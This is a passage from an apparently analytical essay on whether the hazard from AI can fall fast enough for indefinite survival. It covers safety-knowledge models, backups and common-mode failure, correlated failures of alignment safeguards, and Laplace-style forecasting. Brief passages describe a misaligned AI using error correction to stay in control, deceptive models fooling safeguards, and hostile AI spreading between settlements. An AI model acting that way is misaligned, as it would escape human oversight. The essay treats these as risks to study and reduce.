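In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, people have to pay for safety every year, and if they stopped, the hazard would jump back up. Knowledge can last longer. Gan treats safety knowledge as a stock, S, which research adds to and which multiplies the hazard by e^(−S). Adding ln 2, or about 0.69, to the stock halves the hazard. While the capability of AI stays fixed, the hazard rate is

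h × e^(−S),

where h is the hazard rate of systems at that level if nobody knew how to make them safer. (Gan has a second term for the danger of moving to a stronger model, which is zero while nobody does so.) Whether the total is finite now depends only on how S grows:

| Safety knowledge at time t | Hazard rate | Total |
|---|---|---|
| S = a × t | falls by a fixed percentage a year | finite |
| S = κ × ln t | proportional to 1/t^κ | finite only if κ is above 1 |
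| S levels off | levels off at a floor | infinite |

Knowledge therefore has to outgrow the logarithm of time. (As with the hazards close to 1/n, there are borderline cases. If S = ln t + ln(ln t), it pulls ahead of ln t without limit, but the total is still infinite.)

The condition is easier to judge by how long each halving of the hazard takes. Each halving can take longer than the one before, but if the ratio between successive halving times is constant, it must be below two. Suppose the hazard stays at its initial level for a year, then halves, and keeps halving in steps. If each step lasts 1.5 times as long as the previous one, the cumulative hazard over all time equals four years at the initial level. If each lasts 1.9 times as long, it equals twenty years, and if each lasts twice as long, it is infinite.

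This requirement grows slowly because it is logarithmic. To keep pace with ln t from year 1 to year one million, researchers would need to halve the hazard only about twenty times. But they would have to keep making discoveries forever. If they run out after the twentieth halving, the hazard stops falling at about a millionth of its starting level.

Gan's baseline is far more favourable than the minimum. At the usual level of effort, a month of safety research adds 0.086 to S, which cuts all later hazard by 8.3%, so the hazard halves every eight months. If that continued for ever with capability fixed, the total hazard over all future time would equal that of 11.6 months at the starting level.

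This steady progress is an assumption. In Gan's baseline, the speed of learning depends on the *share* of computing power that a company devotes to safety, not the total amount. Discoveries might instead get harder, so that each doubling of cumulative effort adds the same amount to S. Then S would equal κ times the logarithm of cumulative effort. With constant effort, S would be κ × ln t, and survival would require κ to be above 1. If effort grew by a fixed percentage every year, S would grow in proportion to time in the long run, and any κ above zero would be enough.

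An exponentially growing economy can pay for exponentially growing safety research, which makes up for discoveries becoming harder to make. If growth eventually becomes very slow, the hazard will fall fast enough only if each doubling of research effort still cuts it by more than half.

The two approaches also differ on when to pay for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner spends nothing until about 2050, when people are rich enough. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds that companies should do a larger share of their safety research early, because what they learn protects them from then on. The results differ partly because Gan assumes that the danger ends when rapid development does. Still, a society that waits until safety seems affordable gives up years of protection.

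### When capability keeps rising

The hazard h rises as systems become more capable. Safety knowledge must first offset this increase in ln h, and only what remains counts towards outgrowing ln t.

In Gan's illustrative scenario, the hazard would rise about 1,200-fold without any safety knowledge over the 18 months of full-speed development that AI Futures Project assumes. With safety research at the usual rate, it would still rise about 255-fold. For the hazard to stay constant, safety knowledge would have to grow by 0.39 a month, more than four times the usual rate. Even a company that put all its computing power into safety would manage only 0.24, so in this scenario the hazard rises unless developers slow down.

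Some safety knowledge may also stop working on stronger systems. For example, a method for reading one model's internal states could fail on a model with a different design. Gan's baseline assumes that no knowledge is lost, but a variant assumes that half of the existing knowledge is lost over the 18 months. If capability kept rising at that average speed indefinitely, losses would eventually offset all the knowledge that new research added. The stock of knowledge would level off at about 2.2, enough to cut the hazard to roughly a ninth and no further, even if stronger systems were no more dangerous in themselves.

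This makes Wei Dai's point about a technologically mature civilisation stronger than it first seems. If capability stops rising, h stops rising too, and old lessons stay valid. Safety knowledge then only has to grow faster than ln t. Until then, a lasting decline requires researchers to keep ahead of rising capability.

### What a risk ceiling requires

A regulator who sets a fixed ceiling on the hazard imposes a weaker requirement than a finite total hazard over time, because knowledge only has to keep pace with ln h. Gan finds that even a fixed ceiling may be impossible to guarantee.

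Gan's scenario caps the hazard at 4.92% a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each. Without safety knowledge, the final system's hazard would be about 57 times that cap, even leaving out the danger of the last step up to that system. Safety research must therefore halve the hazard about 5.8 times. If all computing power went into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months and all of them 17.2 months. The regulator also promises that no milestone will arrive more than a year late, in case a rival overtakes, which leaves 30 months in all. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can both keep the hazard under the cap and keep every delay within a year.

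Gan also describes a policy that works if research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. The company spends the first year entirely on safety research, then follows the development path it would have followed, a year late. Because its computing power has quadrupled by then, development takes only an eighth of that power instead of half, and the rest can go into safety. Customers get nothing until the 30 months are over. Gan does not establish whether any policy would work between 57% and 69%. If half of the safety knowledge is lost as capability rises, this policy requires research to be more productive than Gan assumes.

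Yet nobody knows how productive safety research is. Gan points out that it has never been measured in units of hazard, and that the scenario's figure is calculated backwards from AI Futures Project's judgement of how far regulation could reduce the risk. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, thinks that current models help safety researchers achieve much more than they could a few years earlier. Gan considers this a reason for optimism, but not a number that a regulator can rely on. A good measurement could show whether a ceiling is feasible over the next 30 months. Eventual survival depends on whether the halvings keep coming quickly enough after that, which one measurement cannot show.

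## Can backups and independent safeguards keep the hazard falling?

Redundancy can lower the hazard without new discoveries, because engineers have long known how to build spare copies. If a catastrophe happens only when several safeguards fail at once, adding another makes it much less likely, as long as the safeguards fail for separate reasons.

### Copies and repair

Suppose something survives as long as at least one of its N copies does. Each copy fails with probability μ in a given period, independently of the others, and the survivors replace any lost copies before the next period begins. All N copies then fail in the same period with probability μ^N. If μ is 10%, two copies reduce the hazard to 1% and nine reduce it to one in a billion. The same formula applies to safeguards if any one of them is enough to prevent the catastrophe.

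Most of this protection comes from the repairs. When each of the nine copies has a 10% chance of being lost per period, repairs raise the average time until all are gone from about 27 periods to a billion.

With a fixed number of copies N, the hazard never falls below μ^N, so everything is eventually lost. The number of copies has to keep growing for there to be a chance of lasting forever.

### How many copies are enough?

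Eubanks gives the example of data stored on hard drives. The owner starts with one drive, adds another every year and rebuilds any that fail, so there are n drives at the start of year n. If each drive has a 50% chance of failing within a year, the hazard, which is the chance that every drive fails in the same year, is 1/2 in the first year, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. The data then has a 28.9% chance of lasting forever. Most of the danger comes in the first year, when there is only one drive. If the owner started with ten drives and then added one a year, the chance would be 99.8%.

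Even one extra copy a year is more than necessary. Sandberg and Armstrong prove that the number of copies can grow as slowly as the logarithm of time. If there are N(t) = log_a t copies in period t, the hazard is

μ^(log_a t) = t^(−p), where p = ln(1/μ)/ln a.

This is a power law, so its total is finite exactly when p is above 1, which means that a must be below 1/μ. For μ = 10%, any a between 1 and 10 will do. With a = 5, the exponent is about 1.43. After rounding up to whole copies, the schedule begins like this:

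| Copies | Periods | Hazard per period | Added to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 5 | 10% | 0.4 |
| 2 | 6 to 25 | 1% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 26 to 125 | 0.1% | 0.1 |
| 4 | 126 to 625 | 0.01% | 0.05 |
| 9 | 390,626 to 1,953,125 | 1 in a billion | 0.0016 |

Each stage lasts five times as long as the one before, but its hazard is only a tenth as high, so it adds half as much to the total. The hazard over the infinite future adds up to 0.8, and the chance of surviving it is about 44%. Nine copies are enough in period one million. With a = 10, each stage would last ten times as long as the one before and add the same amount, so the total would be infinite.

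The count starts in period 2 because the logarithm of 1 is zero, so period 1 would have no copies and nothing would survive it. Sandberg and Armstrong start their product in period 1, a slip that doesn't affect the theorem. They point out that adding a fixed number of copies to the schedule doesn't change whether the total is finite, but it can greatly improve the odds of survival. Three spare copies at every stage would cut each hazard to a thousandth and raise the chance of eventual survival to 99.9%. Period one million would then need twelve copies instead of nine.

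Copying stays manageable too. In the long run, almost all of it replaces failed copies, and each surviving copy must become 1/(1 − μ) copies per period on average, or 1.11 when μ is 10%. (Sandberg and Armstrong give 1/μ, which would be ten, apparently because they confused the share that fails with the share that survives.) Space won't be a problem for a long time either. Copies need matter and cannot spread faster than light, so their number can grow at most as the cube of time, but the number needed grows only logarithmically, which is far slower.

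### When each copy becomes safer

Copies may also become more reliable over time. Suppose each copy's hazard falls as k/t^α. With N copies and repairs in every period, the joint hazard is k^N/t^(αN), which has a finite total if N is above 1/α. A fixed number of copies can therefore have a chance of lasting forever. If k = 10% and α = 1/2, two copies have a harmonic joint hazard of 1%/t and are certain to be lost eventually. Adding a third copy lowers the hazard to 0.1%/t^1.5, which gives a 99.7% chance of lasting forever.

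Sandberg and Armstrong reach a different answer for such cases. They rescale time so that each copy's risk is constant per unit of rescaled time, and conclude that the number of copies must grow with the logarithm of rescaled time. For α below 1, the number must again grow in proportion to log t.

The two answers differ because they assume different repair schedules. The rescaled argument allows one round of repairs per unit of rescaled time, and those units get longer as the copies get safer. In the example, each copy's hazard in year 10,000 is 0.1%, so a copy takes about a century to accumulate the 10% risk it faced in the first year. The probability that all three copies fail within that century is about 1 in 1,200 if repairs happen once a century, and about 1 in 10 million if they happen every year.

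The fixed number is usually the more relevant answer, because someone who can make repairs every year has no reason to stop once the copies become safer. Sandberg and Armstrong also seem to assume regular repairs when α is 1, since they say that one extra copy is then enough.

### Error correction over a billion years

In *AGI and Lock-In*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that redundancy could keep an institution stable for an extremely long time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, could let the institution store its values digitally. In their view, error correction would then remove small faults, and copies in many places would protect against large ones.

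A sample calculation for one petabyte of data, or 8 × 10^15 bits, illustrates how much redundancy is needed. Suppose each bit has a 1.5 × 10^−11 chance per day of flipping, roughly the error rate of ordinary computer memory. An unprotected bit has only a 0.4% chance of staying correct for a billion years. But a computer could store several copies of each bit and reset them all to the majority value once a day. With three copies, two have to flip on the same day to cause an error, and the petabyte collects about two million errors in a billion years. With five copies, three have to flip on the same day, and the whole petabyte has a 99.99% chance of staying correct for that long.

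An earthquake or a careless operator could destroy a whole site, so the data also needs backups elsewhere. Suppose there are five sites, each with a 0.1% chance of destruction per day, and operators restore a lost site within a day. There is then a 99.96% chance that at least one site will be working at all times for a billion years. The complete scheme takes 25 times as much storage as the original data, which an institution could afford for its most important files.

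Because the number of copies is fixed, the hazard has a floor and the scheme will eventually fail. But at these rates its half-life is about 1.5 trillion years, more than a hundred times the age of the universe. An institution of this kind might keep precautions against dangerous AI in force for as long as anyone could care about.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make an exception for worldwide catastrophes and intelligent action, and a hostile AI's actions could be both. Error correction also preserves bad values as faithfully as good ones. If the original contains a flaw, every copy will too. A misaligned AI that had taken control could use the same technique to stay in control.

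### Common-mode failure

A common-mode failure is one cause that defeats every copy or safeguard at once. If it has a constant probability ε in each period, the hazard is

ε + (1 − ε) × μ^N,

which stays above ε however many copies there are, so the hazard has a floor again. Eubanks gives the example of a giant comet that hits the planet.

Extra copies soon stop helping much. Suppose ε is 1 in a million a year and μ is 10%. Six copies give a hazard of about 2 in a million a year, and a seventh lowers it to 1.1 in a million. Any number of further copies could reduce it by at most another 0.1 in a million.

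Sandberg and Armstrong expect common-mode risks to dominate in practice. Some of these risks come from the backup system itself, which might fail to detect that a copy has been lost. They suggest running several independent systems to manage the copies, and a higher level to replace any manager that breaks. The number of managers would have to grow with the logarithm of time. This could reduce internal faults, but external causes would still limit the scheme.

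Partial correlation does much less harm. In one of Sandberg and Armstrong's examples, a fraction r of the M copies always share the same fate and so count as one copy, while the rest are independent. The chance of losing everything is μ^(1 + (1 − r)M). Matching nine independent copies takes 16 copies if half of them are linked and 80 if nine-tenths are. Logarithmic growth in M is still enough, though, because the number of independent copies keeps growing.

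With enough copies, the summability condition therefore becomes a condition on ε. The probability of long-run survival is above zero only if the common-mode hazard has a finite total over time, and adding more copies of the same kind does not lower that hazard.

### Settlements and archives

Settlements on other planets would be good backups against many dangers. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* lists volcanic eruptions, nuclear war and asteroid impacts among the threats a civilisation could outlive by expanding beyond one atmosphere. But it warns that threats that can spread through space could destroy civilisations around many stars.

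Misaligned AI is probably one of the threats that spread. *Space settlement and the time of perils* points out that it could travel between settlements as information, at the speed of light, and quotes Toby Ord's view that the risk from unaligned AGI is "almost completely correlated" across planets.

Extra settlements are backups against some disasters, but they could raise the risk from AI. Suppose ten settlements each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance per century of suffering a disaster. If the disaster is an asteroid impact, the chance that all ten suffer it in the same century is 1 in 10^30. If it is the creation of an AI that goes on to destroy the other nine, one such event is enough to lose all ten, and the chance of that is about 1%, compared with 0.1% for a single settlement.

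A settlement that cuts off all contact is harder for a hostile AI to reach, but nobody will come to rebuild it after an accident. The channels that carry help between settlements could also carry hostile software. Archives of knowledge are useful after a disaster only if people are still alive and free to use them.

### Do AI safeguards fail together?

Combining several safeguards on one AI system is a form of redundancy that engineers call defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten techniques that each fail with probability 10%. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together with a probability of 1 in 10 billion. If the failures are perfectly correlated, that probability is 10%. Even modest correlation can make joint failure much more likely. If 1% of situations defeat all ten techniques, the chance of joint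 failure is at least 1%, a hundred million times higher than under independence.

Dung and Mai check seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that could defeat them, such as a sudden jump in capabilities or a model that only pretends to share its trainers' goals. The techniques that need few resources and are easy to apply have nearly the same weaknesses. These techniques include training a model on human ratings, training it on another AI's ratings, and training a strong model on a weaker one's answers.

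A better pair would be debate, where two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and representation engineering, where researchers alter the internal patterns behind a model's behaviour. Debate might expose a deceptive model that could fool representation engineering, which in turn does not rely on a human's ability to judge the answers. Both could still fail if good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and they support it with argument rather than measurement.

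Other researchers have measured how often AI systems make the same mistakes. These mistakes are much less serious than catastrophes, but their overlap is a fair test of whether different models fail independently.

Much of this work builds on N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the computer follows the majority. In 1986 Knight and Leveson tried it with 27 programmers and found that their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They ran 48 programs on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of these inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the failures had been independent. Many of the faulty programs made the same geometry error. They used the circle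 that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them, which can be a different circle.

Majority voting still helped considerably. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a group of three failed only 131 times. More than two-thirds of the possible groups never failed. But the worst groups failed 419 times, because a vote cannot correct an error that most of a group's programs share.

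Adding voters may not help much either. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs that twelve models had written for 224 problems. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement expected if failures were independent, and voting among five achieved 44%. When all the programs came from the same model, the figures were 27% and 24%. Failures also coincided more on extreme inputs, which is bad for safety because catastrophes are likely to begin in unusual situations.

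The pattern extends beyond programming. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and finds an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly aligned. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3. If N forecasts have equally large errors with correlation ρ, averaging them multiplies the variance of the error by

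ρ + (1 − ρ)/N.

At ρ = 0.77, averaging three forecasts reduces the variance by about 15%, and averaging any number of them reduces it by at most 23%. At ρ = 0.2, a typical value for human forecasts, averaging three reduces it by 53%. The human figure comes from different questions, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) illustrate a common-mode floor. They simulated employers who each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants for the same job, then interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers chose independently at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. With the language models, about 20% got none, and adding employers barely helped them. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, so not all of the 20% should count as error. But in a separate multiple-choice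 test, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance.

It is unclear whether better models will fail more independently. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models were more likely to agree on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models in their study had more distinctive failures than the weaker ones, although programs from the same strong model still tended to fail together. The studies used different tasks and measures, so both findings may be right. For now, a developer who wants independent safeguards has to test particular combinations instead of assuming that using models from different companies is enough.

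Developers can also remove a shared flaw once they know about it. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, every program had to pass 200 tests before the main trial, but those tests didn't catch the geometry error. A test aimed at that error could have kept it out of all the programs. The common-mode hazard from AI could fall similarly, but only if people find the shared flaws before one of them causes a catastrophe, and keep finding new ones as the systems change.

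## Can evidence show that the hazard is falling fast enough?

Nobody can directly observe the hazard from AI. People can note that no catastrophe has happened yet, count smaller failures and ask experts what they expect. Each of these covers a limited period, but surviving indefinitely depends on the hazard at all later times.

### What a finite record leaves open

Suppose the hazard in year n is either 1%/n^0.95 or 1%/n^1.05. In year 30, the first is about 0.04% and the second about 0.03%. Because the exponents lie on opposite sides of 1, the first hazard makes eventual catastrophe certain, while the second leaves an 81% chance of surviving forever. Thirty years without a catastrophe would be very weak evidence for the second, since the chance of surviving those years is 95.8% under the first hazard and 96.3% under the second. Someone who started with even odds between the two would then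 put 50.1% on the second.

Estimating the hazard directly would do better only if the estimates were very precise. The two hazards differ by a factor of only 1.4 in year 30, and don't differ by a factor of 2 until year 1,024. By comparison, Kennedy's and Bundy's estimates for the Cuban missile crisis differ by a factor of more than thirty.

Even perfect measurements of past hazards could not show that the hazard is falling fast enough. However long and steep the measured decline, the hazard could then stay constant, which would make eventual catastrophe certain, or halve every year, which would leave some chance of surviving indefinitely.

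Survival alone is weak evidence even about the present level of the hazard. To rule out a constant hazard of 0.1% a year at the usual 95% standard, people would need about 3,000 years without a catastrophe. If the hazard then halved, they would need about 6,000 more years to confirm the drop in the same way.

Choosing between two continuations of the same record requires a reason to expect that whatever has lowered the hazard so far will keep lowering it. For example, the hazard might have fallen by 10% a year for thirty years in each of two worlds. In the first, engineers have been working through a fixed list of known flaws, and the decline will stop when they finish it. In the second, each year's systems help find the flaws in the next year's, and that process has no obvious end. The figures are identical, but knowing the cause of the decline gives more reason to expect survival in the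 second world. Even there, the conclusion is only as good as the theory of the process, and for AI the theory lacks basic numbers, such as how much a month of safety research lowers the hazard.

### Averaging over possibilities

A forecaster who can't tell which case is true has to give some weight to each. The correct method is to calculate the chance of survival in each case and then average those chances. Averaging the hazards first gives a different answer, which is badly wrong over long periods.

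Suppose the hazard is either zero or 2% a year, for ever, with even odds. If it is zero, survival is certain, and if it is 2%, eventual survival has probability zero, so the overall chance is 50%. The average hazard is 1%, and a constant hazard of 1% would give no chance at all:

| | Survival through 100 years | Through 1,000 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds between zero and 2% | 57% | 50% | 50% |
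| Constant 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 0 |

The average of 1% is correct only for the first year. Each safe year makes the 2% case less likely, because a safe year is more probable if there is no danger. After 100 safe years, the probability of the 2% case has dropped from 50% to about 12%. A forecaster should then multiply that probability by 2%, which gives an expected hazard of about 0.23% for the next year. The expected hazards, updated this way each year, have a finite sum, as they must if the chance of eventual survival is 50%.

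The economist Martin Weitzman found the same effect in 1998 for uncertain discount rates, the rates at which economists reduce the value of future benefits. High rates stop mattering after a short time, and the lowest plausible rate determines the long-run result. A commenter on *The discount rate is not zero* applied this to human survival. The commenter thinks civilisation is more than 50% likely to reach a very stable state, such as one where AI police enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. If that estimate is right, the possibility of not reaching such a state reduces the chance of a very long future by at most half, whereas a constant hazard would reduce it toward zero.

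The argument is sound, but a very low rate isn't enough for surviving forever. If the lowest rate that a forecaster considers possible is 1 in 100,000 a year, the expected hazard never falls below that rate, so its total over all years is infinite and the probability of surviving forever is zero. For that probability to be positive, the forecaster must give some weight to a case in which the total is finite. For example, if the two hazards are equally likely in year 30, the probability of surviving forever is about 41%, and all of it comes from the hazard with exponent 1.05.

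### Laplace's rule of succession

*The Lindy Effect* (Ord 2023) describes how Pierre-Simon Laplace, in the early nineteenth century, studied the problem of estimating a hazard when all we know is that it is constant. The traditional example is the chance that the sun will fail to rise tomorrow, given that it has risen on each of the past n days. An estimate of zero seems too confident, but the estimate should shrink as n grows.

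Call the unknown hazard q, and treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start. For a given q, the chance of surviving N periods is (1 − q)^N. The average over all values of q is the area under that curve:

∫ (1 − q)^N dq = 1/(N + 1), with the integral running from 0 to 1.

The chance of surviving one more period after n safe ones is the chance of surviving n + 1 periods divided by the chance of surviving n, or (n + 1)/(n + 2). The predicted hazard is what remains:

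1 − (n + 1)/(n + 2) = 1/(n + 2).

Suppose somebody learns about a constant hazard only by surviving it. Their estimate of the hazard is 1/2 before the first period, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on. These estimates decline harmonically, so their sum is infinite. The estimate falls even though the hazard itself never changes.

The answer Laplace's rule gives depends on the length of the period chosen. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists who have seen no earthquakes in a region for ten years and want to estimate the chance of another quiet decade. The first counts one safe decade and gets 2/3. The second counts ten safe years and gets 11/21, or about 52%. They disagree because, before seeing any data, the first gave a quiet decade a chance of 1/2 and the second gave it a chance of only 1/11.

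Dividing the ten years ever more finely brings the answer down to 1/2. In general, after T years without the event, the chance of another t years without it becomes

1/(1 + t/T).

Sevilla and Erdil recommend this formula, which gives a predicted hazard rate of 1/(T + t). The decline is still harmonic, so catastrophe is still eventually certain.

For AI, the formula replaces the original problem with that of choosing T. If the dangerous period began with the release of ChatGPT four years ago, the chance of surviving the next century is 1/26, or about 4%. If it began with the first AI research programmes about seventy years ago, the chance is 41%. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the rule overestimates the danger when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the observation period has been short. It could also underestimate the danger from AI, since the absence of a catastrophe with weak systems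 is little evidence about the danger from strong ones.

### A chance that the hazard is zero

Laplace's starting assumption rules out surviving forever, before we consider any evidence. It spreads probability evenly over all constant hazards from 0 to 1, so a hazard of exactly zero has no probability, and every other constant hazard eventually leads to catastrophe.

A commenter on *A toy model for technological existential risk* objected to Laplace's rule for this reason. The discussion compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that causes a catastrophe. The commenter thought there was some chance that the urn held no black balls. Someone who believes this will expect almost no danger from the remaining draws after enough safe ones, whereas someone using Laplace's rule will always expect a black ball eventually.

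Suppose the chance that the hazard is exactly zero is 10%, and the other 90% is spread evenly as before. The probability of surviving N periods is then 0.1 + 0.9/(N + 1), which approaches 10%. Dividing successive values as before gives the predicted hazard after n safe periods:

9/((n + 2)(n + 10)).

For large n this is close to 9/n², which has a finite sum:

| Safe periods so far | Next hazard under Laplace's rule | With a 10% prior chance of zero hazard | Updated chance that the hazard is zero |
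|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% | 10% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 3.8% | 55% |
| 100 | 0.98% | 0.08% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.0009% | 99.1% |

After a thousand safe periods, this forecaster is almost sure that the danger doesn't exist. But the chance of surviving forever, as judged at the start, is still exactly 10%, the probability the forecaster initially gave to there being no danger. These two probabilities are always equal when the hazard is constant.

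The evidence also cannot distinguish a hazard of zero from a tiny one. If the 10% were assigned to a constant hazard of 1 in a million per period, the probability of surviving the first thousand periods would be 99.9% instead of 100%, so those periods would look practically the same. But the probability of eventual survival would be zero.

It is hard to believe that the hazard from AI will be exactly zero as long as anybody can build it. But the 10% probability could equally be assigned to a hazard that declines fast enough. If it were assigned to Garwin's schedule, in which a 1% risk falls by a fifth each year, the overall chance of surviving forever would be about 9.5%. The dispute is then about how much weight such a decline deserves, which again depends on what mechanism would produce it.

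### Gott's argument and the Lindy effect

The astrophysicist Richard Gott reached the harmonic case by a different route. Gott argued that, unless people have reason to think otherwise, they should assume they are observing a thing at a random moment in its lifespan. They then have an even chance of being in the first half, so the median estimate of the time remaining equals the thing's current age. Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and used this reasoning to predict that it would last between 2.66 and 24 more years; it fell twenty years later.

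The Lindy effect is the tendency of things with a long past to have a long future. If the median time remaining always equals the age, the chance that something of age t_0 reaches age t is t_0/t, so the hazard rate is 1/t. *The Lindy effect* (2012), an earlier article with the same title as Ord's, points out that the lifetime distribution usually associated with the effect has a hazard that declines harmonically, as c/t.

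Gott's method has a good record. Ord reports that it gave 95% ranges for how long the 44 plays on Broadway on one day in 1993 would run, and that all 42 that had closed by 2016 did so within their ranges. Of 313 world leaders then in power, 94% left office within theirs. But the ranges were very wide, with the longest total lifespan in each about 39 times the shortest.

This record isn't evidence that hazards fall as 1/t. If someone estimates each person's remaining life once a year and always answers with the person's current age, about half the estimates will be too high and half too low, even though the hazard of death rises steeply with age for most of life. Such estimates can be right on average even when the hazard is rising, so humanity's long past does not show that its hazard is falling.

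### When the fragile cases drop out first

A hazard can also appear to fall in data on many separate cases, even when it stays constant in each one. If half the machines in a large group each have a 10% chance of breaking down in any month, and the other half a 1% chance, 5.5% of the machines will fail in the first month. After twenty months, most of the less reliable machines will have gone, and the monthly failure rate among the survivors will be about 2.2%. After fifty months it will be about 1.1%.

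The same arithmetic applies to a forecaster's beliefs about a single world, with hypotheses in place of machines. The estimated hazard falls this way under Laplace's rule, because survival eliminates the worst hypotheses one after another. Ord calls this an evidential rather than causal increase in robustness.

The predicted hazard can fall even when the actual danger is growing. Suppose the hazard rate is k × t, rising steadily with time, and every value of k from zero up to some limit is equally likely. Averaging the survival curves gives a chance of survival that eventually falls as 1/t², which means a predicted hazard rate of about 2/t. A forecaster who knows that the danger grows every year would still be correct to predict a smaller hazard after each safe century, because long survival is evidence that k is small. Ord proves that the same happens when the hazard grows as any power of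 time, but finds that it doesn't when the hazard grows exponentially. The predicted hazard rate then levels off at the growth rate, so if the danger grows by 3% a year, the prediction settles at 3% a year.

To tell a real improvement from the loss of fragile cases, researchers have to inspect individual cases or run the same one repeatedly. They can do this with the everyday failures of AI systems, but not with a catastrophe that can happen only once.

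### The failure rates of AI agents

A debate about AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, shows how hard it is to detect a declining hazard even with plenty of data. The failures in this debate are unfinished software projects and wrong answers, not catastrophes, but the statistical problem is the same.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, records how long each task takes a skilled human and how often each agent completes it. Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, and Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that this is because they have a constant chance of failing for every minute the task would take a human. Each agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent at the time, this was 59 minutes. A constant hazard predicts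 that its success rate would be 80% on tasks of 19 minutes, and METR's estimate for that success rate was 15 minutes, within the margin of error.

Ord withdrew the proposal in February 2026, after a new analysis using a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution. The hazard in this distribution is proportional to t^(k−1), so it is constant if k is 1, rises if k is larger and falls if k is smaller. The estimates of k were below 1 for every agent and mostly near 0.6, compared with 0.37 for humans. Ord concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that an agent that has got through the first part of a task is less likely to fail in the next.

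Even if that is right, the hazard falls too slowly to allow endless survival. With k at 0.6, it falls as 1/t^0.4, and the total hazard under any Weibull curve is infinite. METR's curve, the log-logistic, fits slightly better, but its hazard approaches harmonic decline, so its total is also infinite. These infinite totals follow from the choice of curve. As Ord mentions in a footnote to the earlier paper, the standard definition of a hazard rate requires the cumulative hazard to grow without bound, so anyone who fits an ordinary lifetime distribution has already assumed that everything fails eventually.

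The two curves also give different estimates for short tasks. The task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time is one-twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the log-logistic, and the data cannot show which curve is right.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, makes a more basic objection. Each point on METR's curve combines many tasks, and some are harder per minute than others. Runs on the hard tasks fail early, like the bad machines, so the combined hazard falls even if the hazard within each task is constant. Ord had raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao proves that tasks with constant hazards can produce a curve of METR's type if it is no steeper than a certain slope, and that tasks with rising hazards can produce exactly the same curve. When Zhao simulated tasks of varying difficulty, each with a constant hazard, a Weibull fit gave a k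 of 0.53, which looks like a clear decline.

Repeated runs of the same task can show whether the hazard falls as a task goes on or whether tasks just have different constant hazards. Suppose half of all tasks have a 10% chance of failure at each step and half have a 1% chance. An agent then completes 47% of tasks with twenty steps. On tasks with ten steps, the chance that two separate runs of the same task both succeed is also 47%, because two runs of ten steps are as risky as one run of twenty. The two figures match for any mixture of constant hazards. One long run would be safer than two short ones if the hazard fell during a task, and riskier if it rose.

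Zhao applied this test to METR's records, which contain tens of thousands of runs, and found no evidence of a decline within tasks for any agent. For the five most capable agents in the older of two data sets, the results point towards a rising hazard. In the newer set, the results depend on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao notes that failing to detect a decline does not prove there is none. The test assumes, among other things, that separate runs of a task are independent and that a long task is like a short one that continues for longer. If long tasks are more difficult per minute, the hazard would seem to rise for that reason alone. Cutting the same task off at several lengths could check this.

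These studies also measure time from the start of a task to its end, whereas the summability condition concerns risk from year to year. The hazard could fall or rise within tasks without the yearly risk to the world doing the same.

### What expert forecasts imply

Without data on catastrophes, people rely on expert opinion. In September 2026, Anthropic's head of alignment science put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such a figure sounds scientific but has no data behind it. That is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the figure as a measurement. As a statement of belief, the estimate implies an average hazard of at least 1.05% a year, but one probability for one date doesn't show whether the hazard is rising or falling.

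Forecasts for several dates show how forecasters expect the hazard to change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of AI experts in May and June 2026. The survey asked about a less extreme event than extinction, an AI-related catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity within five years. The median forecast is 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100 if AI progress is rapid, and 0.08%, 1% and 2% if it is slow. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) also reports the experts' forecasts without assuming either pace of progress, which are 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050.

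These forecasts are cumulative chances, not hazards. With rapid progress, the chance that a catastrophe comes between 2031 and 2050 is 4%, and dividing that by the 99% chance of reaching 2031 without one gives a hazard of 4.04%, or about 0.21% a year. Treating each catastrophe as the first of its kind, the yearly figures are:

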